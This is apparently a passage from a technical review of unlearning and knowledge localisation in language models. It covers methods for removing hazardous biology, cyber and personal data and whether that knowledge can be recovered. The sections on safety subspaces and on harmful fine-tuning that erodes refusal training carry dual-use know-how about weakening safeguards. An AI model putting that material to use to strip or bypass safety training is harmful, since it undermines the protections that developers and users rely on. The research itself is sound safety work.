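With PCA, the retain term roughly doubles the score, and adding the size term to it contributes almost nothing more. PCA directions overlap heavily with retained ones, so subtracting them without the retain term damages the rest of the model. The retain term helps less with class probes because their directions overlap less with retained ones. Finding the forget subspace is therefore not enough to protect the rest of the model, and in this experiment a weighted penalty provided most of the additional protection.

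However, the researchers got these results by running an optimiser for 100 steps, which stopped before it reached the minimum, rather than by using the exact formula. With PCA and the same settings, the exact solution would have barely changed the model. When tuned separately, the exact solution worked about as well in five of six configurations, but it scored only 0.65 with PCA on a classifier trained from scratch. So the number of optimiser steps is another setting that affects the balance, at least for PCA.

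The soft penalty didn't transfer directly to language. The researchers used Unmerge to try to remove 20 TOFU authors from Llama 3.2 3B. With ordinary PCA directions, the average overlap with retained directions was about 0.9, and the model forgot the retained authors along with the 20. They then switched to a hard projection, removing the 1,024 leading retained directions before looking for forget directions, and set λ to zero. The edited model reached a forget quality of 0.131 and a utility of 0.630, compared with 0.094 and 0.633 for RMU, the method Li and colleagues used to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B.

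This result is promising but not decisive, because both methods pass the 0.05 threshold and the comparison comes from a single run in which Unmerge had some tuning and RMU used default settings. The edit also used α = 64, so it subtracted 64 times the fine-tuning change along the chosen directions. As noted in the paper, this goes far beyond undoing the fine-tuning.

### LOCUS: all three families in one method

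A subspace method can find directions that work for unlearning without showing that the model uses them for the unwanted ability. SSPU, the 2025 method that removed most cybersecurity knowledge through layer 3 of a small Gemma model, takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Where, What, and How to Forget* argues that successfully intervening along such directions doesn't establish that the ability needs them or that they are separate from other abilities. Its method, LOCUS (November 2026), therefore first tests which parts of the model affect the answers.

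LOCUS pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on a similar topic. It replaces a component's activation on the hazardous question with its activation on the harmless one and measures how much the score of the correct answer falls. It also makes the reverse swap and measures how much the score rises. It then ranks the components by the sum of the two effects. LOCUS keeps the top fifth of the layers, then the top fifth of the blocks within those layers, then the top fifth of the weight matrices within those blocks.

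The second stage edits the chosen matrices. For each pair of questions, LOCUS subtracts the harmless input to the matrix from the hazardous one. It finds the main directions of these differences, projects out the main directions of inputs from 2,048 benign examples, and calls the resulting basis Q. The edited matrix is

W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ)

At λ = 1, the matrix's output no longer depends on the input's component along Q. Any input that lies within the span of the benign directions is orthogonal to Q, so the edit doesn't change the output for it, and this stage satisfies the null-space constraint for those inputs. LOCUS keeps enough benign directions to cover at least 95% of the variation in the benign examples, up to a maximum of 64 directions.

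In the third stage, LOCUS trains the model for 100 steps to do worse on hazardous questions. At each step, it projects the forget gradient against gradients from benign data, then updates only the 1% of weights in the chosen matrices that seem most important to the hazardous ability. The 1% limit applies only to this stage, since the projection in an earlier stage can change every weight in a matrix.

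Restricting a projected update to certain weights can bring back some alignment with the benign gradients, as can an optimiser's rescaling. On Qwen3-8B, the restricted gradient had an average alignment of only 0.028 with the benign gradients, on a scale from 0 to 1. But that figure is for the gradient before AdamW rescales it, so it doesn't show whether the actual weight change had similarly low alignment.

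The paper tests LOCUS on WMDP by editing a separate copy of each model for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The WMDP column shows average accuracy across the three subjects. Utility is the average fraction of performance retained on five general benchmarks, and the last columns show two of these.

| Method | WMDP | Utility | MMLU | WikiText-2 perplexity |
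|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.1% | 100% | 67.4% | 8.42 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8% | 87.4% | 56.8% | 14.85 |
| Gradient difference | 41.3% | 91.2% | 60.2% | 11.20 |
| Representation-based method | 42.9% | 94.0% | 62.5% | 9.85 |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% | 64.9% | 8.91 |

LOCUS produced slightly more forgetting than gradient ascent and much less damage. The edits were also fairly specific. Removing biology lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.8% to 37.8%, but accuracy on its cybersecurity and chemistry questions fell by less than one point each.

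The utility figures for the competing methods can't be right, because each is higher than all five of the results it is supposed to average. Gradient ascent, for example, retained at most 86% of the original performance on any benchmark. Averaging the five ratios, with higher perplexity counted as a loss, gives about 79% for gradient ascent, 87% for gradient difference and 92% for the representation-based method. LOCUS's 95.8% is correct, so the mistake understates its advantage.

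Another inconsistency, in the opposite direction, is between the main table and a test that varied how many weights LOCUS could edit in its third stage. In that test, editing 1% of the weights gave a WMDP accuracy of 41.2% and a utility of 96.1%, while editing 5% gave 38.8% and 91.8%. The main table reports nearly the same forgetting as the 5% setting but four points more utility, and the paper doesn't explain how the settings differed.

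Removing the causal search from LOCUS hurt results the most on all three models tested, and removing the final stage of projected training hurt them the least. In a separate comparison at a WMDP accuracy of about 43%, steering the edit away from benign directions raised utility only from 94.8% to 95.7%, although the benefit grew with stronger edits. LOCUS also includes a control missing from QR-Erase, which compares the chosen components with the same number of random ones. Editing the chosen ones generally removed much more of the target knowledge when the edit was small. The difference narrowed for larger edits, as expected, because a large random selection is more likely to include the important components.

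LOCUS beat plain gradient ascent and gradient difference, but the paper doesn't compare it with NPO, SimNPO, OrthoGrad or UNLEARN, so its lead may reflect the weakness of the older methods as well as the value of finding a subspace. A more informative experiment would compare a penalty, a gradient projection and a direct weight edit using the same retained examples and estimated directions, with equal tuning. Unmerge's comparison with Kodge and colleagues' hard projection comes closest, since both methods use activations from the same two sets of images. The soft penalty did better in that comparison.

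## Does unwanted knowledge have a subspace of its own?

Subspace methods can limit damage to retained abilities only if the unwanted task has some directions that those abilities don't need. UNLEARN's question-answering results suggest that some pairs of tasks have separate directions, but there are theoretical reasons to expect overlap, and several experiments have found it.

### Why features share directions

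A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers often model it as a direction in a layer's activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Some of the features' directions must overlap, because a space can't hold more mutually orthogonal directions than it has dimensions, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

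For example, a layer with two dimensions can store three features along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are active together, the same procedure recovers each at only half strength. The arrangement works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

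Suppose we want the model to forget the first feature. Projecting out (1, 0) removes it completely but weakens the other two by a quarter. If we instead protect the other two, we can't remove anything, because they span the whole plane.

In a large layer, the overlap between any two features can be much smaller. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the average squared cosine between them can be as low as about 0.0002, so removing one feature could leave each of the others almost unchanged. Removing 400 directions would remove about 10% of the squared length of a randomly oriented feature. Superposition therefore rules out perfect separation, but the damage depends on how many directions the task occupies and how crowded the layer is. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes toy networks in which features stay nearly orthogonal at low compression but interfere substantially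 at high compression. *Toy Models of Superposition* cautions that it is very unclear how far such results extend to real networks, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features are more complicated than a single direction.

Superposition is a bigger problem for methods that select individual weights. Suppose a forget task depends on two weights along (1, 1) and a retained task depends on them along (1, −1). Both weights matter equally to both tasks, so no ranking of weights can separate the tasks, but a method that selects directions can, because the two directions are orthogonal. Xiao and colleagues make this argument for ReGLU, which chooses directions from activations. On WMDP, ReGLU with gradient difference lowered average accuracy on biosecurity and cybersecurity from 54.6% to 35.1%. VILA and FILA, which start from weight-importance scores,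 lowered it to 38.1% and 50.2%.

However, ReGLU's weight change overlapped with the main retained directions more than a random direction would. On Xiao and colleagues' measure of orthogonality to those directions, where 1 means completely orthogonal, ReGLU scored 0.87, VILA 0.82 and FILA 0.70, while a random direction would score above 0.98. Without its orthogonality penalty, ReGLU scored the same as VILA.

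### Does safety have its own directions?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training creates a subspace that affects only safety. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each layer, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which developers had trained to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. They used the main directions of this difference as the candidate safety subspace. They also built a second candidate subspace from base models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

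They then trained the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems, on 4,000 harmful answers, or on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini rate the models' responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5.

If Δ is the weight change from this further training and P projects onto the candidate subspace, the two edited models are

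W_keep = W_aligned + PΔ

W_remove = W_aligned + (I − P)Δ

The first keeps only the part of the change inside the subspace, and the second removes that part. Ponkshe and colleagues used randomly selected alignment directions and directions from a random matrix as controls.

Measured by squared size, the alignment subspace contained no more of the harmful update than of the mathematics update, and no more of either than a random subspace did. A subspace specific to safety should have contained more of the harmful update. But for both updates, the part inside the alignment subspace had more effect than an equally large part in random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that any weight change in the alignment directions has a large effect.

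Removing the alignment directions from the mixed update lowered both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy. Compared with removing random directions, it lowered accuracy faster but harmfulness at a similar rate. A defence based on this subspace would therefore sacrifice more useful learning than one based on random directions, with no clear gain in safety.

The detailed results for keeping directions are less symmetrical than this conclusion suggests. The table shows how much of each update's effect survived when the model kept only a quarter of the directions. The percentages are calculated from the published scores, using the random-matrix control.

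| Model | Mathematics gain, alignment directions | Mathematics gain, random directions | Rise in harm, alignment directions | Rise in harm, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the two smallest models, the alignment directions roughly doubled both effects. In the other three, they increased harmfulness much more than mathematics accuracy. The full mathematics gain in those three models was only 7 to 11 percentage points, so small errors change the percentages a lot. Still, the results don't rule out a subspace that matters more to safety than to mathematics, even if it matters to both.

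### Overlap doesn't rule out a separate part

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace without assuming where it was, by comparing the main directions of different updates. For two updates V and W, they took enough directions to account for a chosen share of each update's squared size. If the columns of Q_V and Q_W are those directions, and there are k_V and k_W of them, the overlap is

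‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W)

Like LOCUS's measure, this overlap ranges from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 if one lies inside the other. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k_V, k_W)/d, which is 0.2 for subspaces with 200 and 400 directions in 2,000 dimensions.

Since alignment and harmful training affect safety in opposite ways, Ponkshe and colleagues expected the alignment and harmful updates to share the most directions. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but these two were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. The harmful and mathematics updates overlapped more. This may be partly because both started from the aligned model, while the alignment update started from the base model. But the difference in starting points can't explain the results for models trained only on safe answers, where the safety update overlapped most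 with the mathematics update.

These are good reasons to doubt that the main directions of a safety update are specific to safety. But UNLEARN needs only some directions that the tasks don't share. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share nine directions have an overlap of 0.9, yet each still has one direction of its own. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't remove the mathematics directions from the safety subspace before testing it, which would have been equivalent to UNLEARN's discrimination step.

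Their experiment on activations has the same limitation. They compared mathematics prompts with two sets of harmful prompts and found that the harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics. The largest directions in activations may mostly represent what all text has in common. In *Unmerge*'s TOFU experiment, the overlap was about 0.9, but the method still passed the forgetting test after removing the leading retained directions.

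The results held when Ponkshe and colleagues edited single layers and when they used a different kind of safety training. In the two models they tested for general ability, MMLU accuracy stayed within about one point. The trade-off they found was therefore between harmful behaviour and newly learned mathematics, rather than general ability as a whole.

Safety may also be harder to separate than facts. Deciding whether to refuse requires understanding requests on almost any topic, whereas an invented author's birthplace has little to do with most other abilities. The safety findings are therefore more relevant to broad habits, such as producing toxic comments, than to isolated facts. Even so, Ilharco and colleagues reduced toxicity by subtracting a task vector, with little damage to general text prediction. For skills such as arithmetic, the main concern is the overlap that Lizzo and Heck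 found directly.

### Evidence for partial separation

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, reached a more optimistic conclusion using LoRA. They trained models to refuse harmful requests, using only safety examples, and compared LoRA, which trains low-rank corrections to the weights, with training all the weights. Both methods lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) against Llama 3.1 8B from 18.3% to below 1%. MMLU accuracy fell from 54.5% to 53.5% with LoRA, but to 9.3% with full training. The fully trained models often refused harmless questions, so the lower score doesn't necessarily reflect lost knowledge.

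Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to the correction being largely orthogonal to the main directions of the original weights. Near-orthogonality is weak evidence here, as it is for task vectors, because a random correction would show it too. The finding also doesn't directly contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who trained all the weights and compared updates with each other. Their results may partly reflect how full training spreads changes across the weights. Teaching a model to refuse is also a different problem from removing knowledge it already has.

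Other studies find that safety updates are concentrated in a few stable directions, but other abilities, such as mathematics, could still depend on the same directions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different refusal examples produce gradients in nearly the same few directions. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), the safety subspace of Llama 2 7B Chat kept an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with its original directions after a series of fine-tunings, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces. But SafeAnchor constrains training to preserve safety, which may have produced some of that stability.

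Partial separation can still be useful. *ASCENT* (2026) describes a method that periodically restores safety while a model learns a new task. Applying the full safety gradient interfered substantially with the new task. Restricting the gradient to a low-rank structure reduced the interference but did not eliminate it. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) treats safety as highly entangled in ordinary weights and aims to increase separation by changing how the weights are represented.

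Memorised text offers a clearer example of separable structure. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the weight directions a model uses to recite its training data by ordering directions by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Suppose that each of 100 memorised passages has a curvature of 50 along its own direction and zero along the others, and that a general skill has a curvature of 2 along one direction for every passage. Averaged over the passages, each memorised direction has a curvature of only 0.5, while the shared direction still has 2. Directions with low average curvature are therefore good candidates for narrow knowledge.

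In one layer of OLMo 2 7B, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Singular value decomposition of the weights gave a less consistent ordering, which suggests that the directions that account for most of a matrix aren't always the best for separating knowledge. UNLEARN decomposes a task matrix instead of the original weights, so its directions may separate knowledge better than those from the original weights.

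Removing the flat directions suppressed memorised text, including passages that the researchers hadn't targeted. It also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts, while logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text survived. Removing a single topic requires separating one kind of narrow knowledge from another, but the flat directions only separated narrow knowledge from general skills.

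### Does forgetting depend on finding the right weights?

Attribution methods estimate which parts of a model contribute to an answer. These estimates do not establish whether forgetting the answer requires changing those parts, since a change elsewhere might cancel their contribution.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the two questions can have different answers. They studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations in a few layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a single layer.

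Edits did not work better in layers with strong tracing effects, which suggests that the best place to edit a fact is not necessarily where the model stores it. In layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

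ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation in success to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including lowering the probability of the true answer, which is closer to unlearning. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, even if only some do, so an edit in one layer can override information from another.

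Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked the same question about unlearning. They focused on the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The value vectors vᵢ are rows of a weight matrix, and the input determines the number mᵢ that scales each one. Lee and colleagues used three attribution methods to choose the 10% of value vectors most relevant to 20 TOFU authors, then applied NPO only to those vectors. As a control, they chose 10% at random.

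They measured the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention as the area under a curve. They also recorded the logarithm of forget quality when utility was 95% of its original value. Higher is better for both.

| Vectors chosen by | Llama 3.1 8B, area | Llama 3.1 8B, forget quality | OLMo 2 7B, area | OLMo 2 7B, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
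| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random choice did best on every measure. In follow-up tests on Llama, WAGLE sometimes had a slightly larger area than random choice, but its forget quality was always lower.

One reply is that these attribution methods pick the wrong weights. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning results differed greatly depending on how they located the knowledge. They distinguish the stage where a model looks up a fact from the later stage where it extracts the answer. Methods that trace effects on the output may select weights from the later stage, and the 2024 preprint suggests that an attacker could then recover the fact another way.

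Lee and colleagues tested this reply by controlling where the knowledge was stored. They first trained a model on the retained authors, then taught it the other 20 while changing only a random 10% of the value vectors. They then tried to unlearn those 20 by changing either the same vectors or a different 10%. Across two models, four unlearning methods and five runs of each, they found no statistically significant difference between the two choices, and every p-value was above 0.3. With NPO on Llama, for example, the area was 0.619 for the correct vectors and 0.625 for the others.

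They also trained the feed-forward outputs directly to match those of the model that had never seen the 20 authors. The other vectors could reproduce these outputs about as well as the correct ones. This makes sense given how many vectors were available. In Llama 3.1 8B, 10% is about 46,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, while the forget set has only 400 questions. Many different changes to those weights would cancel the answers to these questions and have little effect on other answers.

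The experiment shows that weights attributed to a piece of knowledge aren't uniquely needed to suppress it, but it has important limits. Finding no significant difference over five runs doesn't prove that location is irrelevant. None of the average forget-quality scores came close to passing TOFU's test, so the experiment compares partly successful attempts at unlearning. Lee and colleagues also caution that confining new knowledge to chosen vectors is artificial and may not represent ordinary training. Because they selected whole value vectors, they didn't test whether combinations of weights form separate directions.

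Their main scores also measure a model's outputs, and suppressing an answer may leave the stored information in place. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that existing methods barely changed the weight vectors that encoded a concept, whereas directly removing those vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found in *LACUNA* that targeting the weights known to store the information helped, including against attempts to recover it.

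## What happens when the location is known or the separation is trained in?

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers running experiments on localisation can't check whether an attribution method found the right place. LACUNA, a benchmark that Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, avoids this problem by fixing the location before the model learns the fact. Other researchers train models so that unwanted knowledge collects in weights they can later delete. Both approaches test whether removal does less collateral damage when the unwanted knowledge actually has its own location.

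### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues continued pretraining two open models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights and OLMo 3 with 7 billion, on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal data. The personal data described 1,200 people in six groups. Each group had its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change all of them. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models didn't memorise enough of the personal data.

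Three groups supplied the people to forget and three supplied the people to retain, so the forget data occupies a known 15% of the eligible weights. The forget and retain questions are also about different details, such as driver's licences and email addresses. This difference makes the task easier, since some methods did poorly in early trials when both sets covered the same kind of detail.

The precision score measures whether unlearning changed the right weights. Each weight gets a number, such as the distance it moved during unlearning. Precision is the probability that a random weight inside the forget mask has a higher number than a random weight outside it. Suppose two weights inside the mask moved by 0.3 and 0.1, and two outside moved by 0.2 and 0.05. The inside weight moved further in three of the four pairs, so the precision is 0.75. Random changes would score about 0.5. Boglioni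 and colleagues also tried other numbers, including how far each weight moved back towards its value before the model learned the personal data. They used the best result for each method.

The table shows results for email addresses in the 1B model. The middle columns give the share of answer tokens the model still got right.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
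| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

The oracle is given the forget mask and can change only the weights inside it. This guarantees high precision, which probably falls short of 1 only because some of those weights barely moved. It doesn't guarantee good forgetting or retention, but both were excellent. SimNPO also suppressed most of the addresses, but it spread its changes almost evenly over weights inside and outside the mask.

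The oracle's advantage in limiting collateral damage was much larger in the 7B model. SimNPO lowered that model's MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5. The settings may explain part of this gap, since SimNPO's retain loss had a sixth of the weight of its forget loss, while the oracle's had half.

To test whether the forgotten data could return, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each model on other people's details, then asked about each forgotten person 200 times. The oracle leaked email addresses for the fewest people. SimNPO resisted the recovery of phone numbers and driver's licences as well as the oracle did, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model. SimNPO also suppressed phone numbers more than the oracle did in both models. Changing the right weights therefore helped prevent recovery of some data,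 but it wasn't always necessary.

### What the oracle needed besides the location

The oracle trains with gradient difference, so it combines the correct location with an ordinary penalty. Boglioni and colleagues also tried pure gradient ascent inside the mask, but chose gradient difference because it kept the retained answers stable while still forgetting well. A retain loss may therefore be useful even when the exact location of the unwanted data is known.

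The comparison lacks controls that use gradient difference with no mask and with a random mask of the same size. Without them, we can't tell how much of the oracle's success came from changing the *right* 15% of the weights rather than from changing only 15%. Lee and colleagues included such a control in their TOFU experiment and found that the correct value vectors worked no better than others.

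Of the methods tested, AlphaEdit is the most similar to a subspace method, and it forgot the least. It is a knowledge-editing method that projects each change onto the null space of the activations it is meant to protect, then applies the change to the output matrices of feed-forward layers. It kept MMLU steady but left most of the email addresses in place, and it still damaged the retained answers. Boglioni and colleagues found that the activations for the forget and retain questions overlapped heavily because the questions had the same format. Stronger settings lowered the scores on both sets of questions almost equally.

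Any projection has this difficulty when directions overlap. The damage to the 7B model also has a simpler explanation. The tuned version computed its protected directions from Wikipedia alone, so its null-space constraint didn't cover the retained people. The 1B version included retain data and still did damage, presumably because the constraint was only approximate. AlphaEdit's failure shows a risk of null-space constraints, but it doesn't test UNLEARN, because AlphaEdit doesn't train a task matrix or compare it with a related one.

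### Weights are not directions

LACUNA is also an unfavourable setting for subspace methods in general. Its masks consist of scattered individual weights, and restricting a weight change to scattered entries tends to raise its rank. For example, a change with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has rank one, but if training can change only the diagonal entries, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rank is two. The change made by training on the injected data is therefore less likely to be concentrated in a few directions than a change from ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting only a few directions would also change weights all over the matrix, which would lower the method's precision even if the directions were good.

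Boglioni and colleagues tried masks made of whole attention heads and neurons, and the models memorised the data about equally well. They chose scattered weights because these don't depend on a model's architecture. A version of LACUNA with structured masks would be a fairer test for methods that edit components or directions.

Knowing where a fact is stored may also not be enough to decide where to edit. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained synthetic facts into Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of weights, then compared unlearning through a LoRA correction with unlearning through the model's main weights. Their localisation score distinguished the storage locations almost perfectly, at 0.981 on the same scale as LACUNA's precision. But the true location was the better place to edit for only 17 of 36 facts, while LoRA was the better place for 35.

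The figure of 17 may reflect how easy LoRA was to edit rather than a failure of localisation. If half of the facts were in each location, and LoRA was nearly always easier to edit, the match would be close to half however good the localisation was. The experiment shows that the kind of weights can matter more than where the fact is, at least for NPO, the only unlearning method it used.

Qian and colleagues also compared ways of choosing weights on LACUNA's 7B model. With gradient difference, the methods ranked differently for different kinds of personal data, and repeating the comparison with new random seeds reversed the order of the top two. All the methods selected whole columns of a weight matrix. Because LACUNA's masks are scattered, each column should contain a mix of forget, retain and other weights, so none of the methods could have isolated the forget data.

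### Looking up a fact or reporting it

*Mechanistic Unlearning* suggests that researchers should ask what the chosen weights do, as well as whether they affect the answer. Its main experiment uses facts about athletes' sports to test the earlier distinction between layers that look up a fact and later components that extract the answer.

The researchers worked with Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. For comparison, they also selected components using causal tracing and a faster approximation of it, which rank components by their effect on the output. They then fine-tuned the selected components to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a wrong sport, with a retain loss on other athletes and on general text. Most of the methods could change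 the same number of weights.

On multiple-choice questions, which the fine-tuning hadn't used, the models edited in the lookup layers gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the others. The researchers also retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This retraining recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts after edits to the lookup layers, but up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing. In the models edited using causal tracing, a classifier could still read the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

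Causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, consistent with Hase and colleagues' doubts about it. The lookup layers' advantage has limits. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player, most choices of components performed about equally. The researchers could use relearning to compare the methods only in the experiment with selected athletes, because the other facts were either too easy or too hard to relearn, whichever unlearning method was used. Finding the lookup layers required manual analysis of a narrow kind of fact, which would be hard to repeat for a broad subject such as virology.

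### Confining knowledge during training

Instead of searching a finished model, developers can decide in advance where it will learn something. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to do this. In ordinary training, an example x changes weight i by −ηgᵢ(x), where η is the step size and gᵢ(x) is the gradient. The simplest form of routing changes it by

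−η mᵢ(x) gᵢ(x)

where mᵢ(x) is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. Developers route the unwanted material to a reserved part of the network and delete that part after training. LACUNA uses the same technique to put personal data in its masks.

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients that pass through activations, which also affects the training of earlier layers. In their largest experiment, they trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units initially raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on biology papers.

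A short round of training on general text repaired most of the damage. Cloud and colleagues then gave the model two biology examples to see whether it would recover. The loss on biology papers was still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for general text. The difference hardly changed when they ignored the 20 routed tokens, so the deletion had affected virology beyond those tokens.

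They explain this spread by absorption. Once the reserved units have learned features useful for virology, these units also help predict related unlabelled text. The model then makes smaller errors on that text, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. In a smaller experiment on children's stories about forests, routing removed more than data filtering did when some of the forest stories had no label. It also did worse on the retained stories, and its performance on them fell further as more data was routed.

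Cloud and colleagues list UNLEARN among the methods that try to locate a task's weights after training. They suspect that identifying the right part of a trained network is very difficult, and say this may be why models can quickly relearn pruned concepts.

### The price of deletable biology

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with selective gradient masking, which masks weight gradients throughout the network so that forget examples can change only the reserved weights. A sample of retain examples passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, which trains the rest of the network to work without those weights. All other text updates the model normally.

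They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

The table shows the damage as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less compute.

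| Knowledge | Gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and slightly reduced general knowledge. The filtered models gained general knowledge because they used the same amount of compute on fewer subjects. In subjects close to biology, masking did less damage than the strict filter but much more than the weak one. Even a model trained from the start to separate biology from everything else also lost a good deal of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry when biology was removed.

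The deletion was hard to reverse. When trained further on biology, the model needed 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's loss, as many as a model trained with strict filtering. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representations of the forget set, needed only 50.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much mislabelled data leaks into the rest of the network by trying to remove Spanish from a bilingual model. The model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without labels, but after deletion its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. These models are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

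A less obvious drawback is that the model never became very good at biology. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85% before deletion, because so few weights could learn from the labelled articles. That defeats the purpose if a developer wants to give trusted users a full version. Looser masking and a larger reserved part reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, but weakened the removal to 88%.

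### Does separation itself reduce the damage?

Wybitul and colleagues used the same masking to vary the separation of biology while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six 254-million-weight models on Wikipedia, with masking in the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They then left the reserved weights in place and applied ordinary unlearning methods that did not use the location of those weights.

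To check the separation, they compared the final-layer activations for biology articles with those for other articles, using three measures of separation between the two sets. All three rose as masking increased, with the largest increase between 40% and 60% masking. Medicine, chemistry and environment articles also moved away from the unrelated subjects, but only a third to a quarter as much as biology did. This may be due to absorption, since those articles contain some biology.

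They compared collateral damage once each method had raised a model's biology loss by 0.4. Weighted gradient ascent gave the fourfold difference in retain loss described earlier, and the ratio for RMU was also about four. For weight divergence regularisation, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values, the ratio was 1.3 and the error ranges overlapped.

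The unlearning method mattered even more than the separation. RMU raised retain loss about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularisation did, so it did less damage to the most entangled model than weight divergence regularisation did to the most separated ones. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, separation again reduced the damage about fourfold with weighted gradient ascent, but the results with RMU showed no clear pattern.

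Wybitul and colleagues caution that masking may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. One obvious candidate is how much biology they knew, since the fully masked model had the same architecture and reserved weights as the one with the 85% penalty and so probably started with much less to forget. Measuring each model against its own starting loss only partly corrects for this. Masking also moves biology knowledge into a small set of weights, so the results may reflect the benefit of a compact location as well as that of separate representations.

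### Removable modules and removable low-rank corrections

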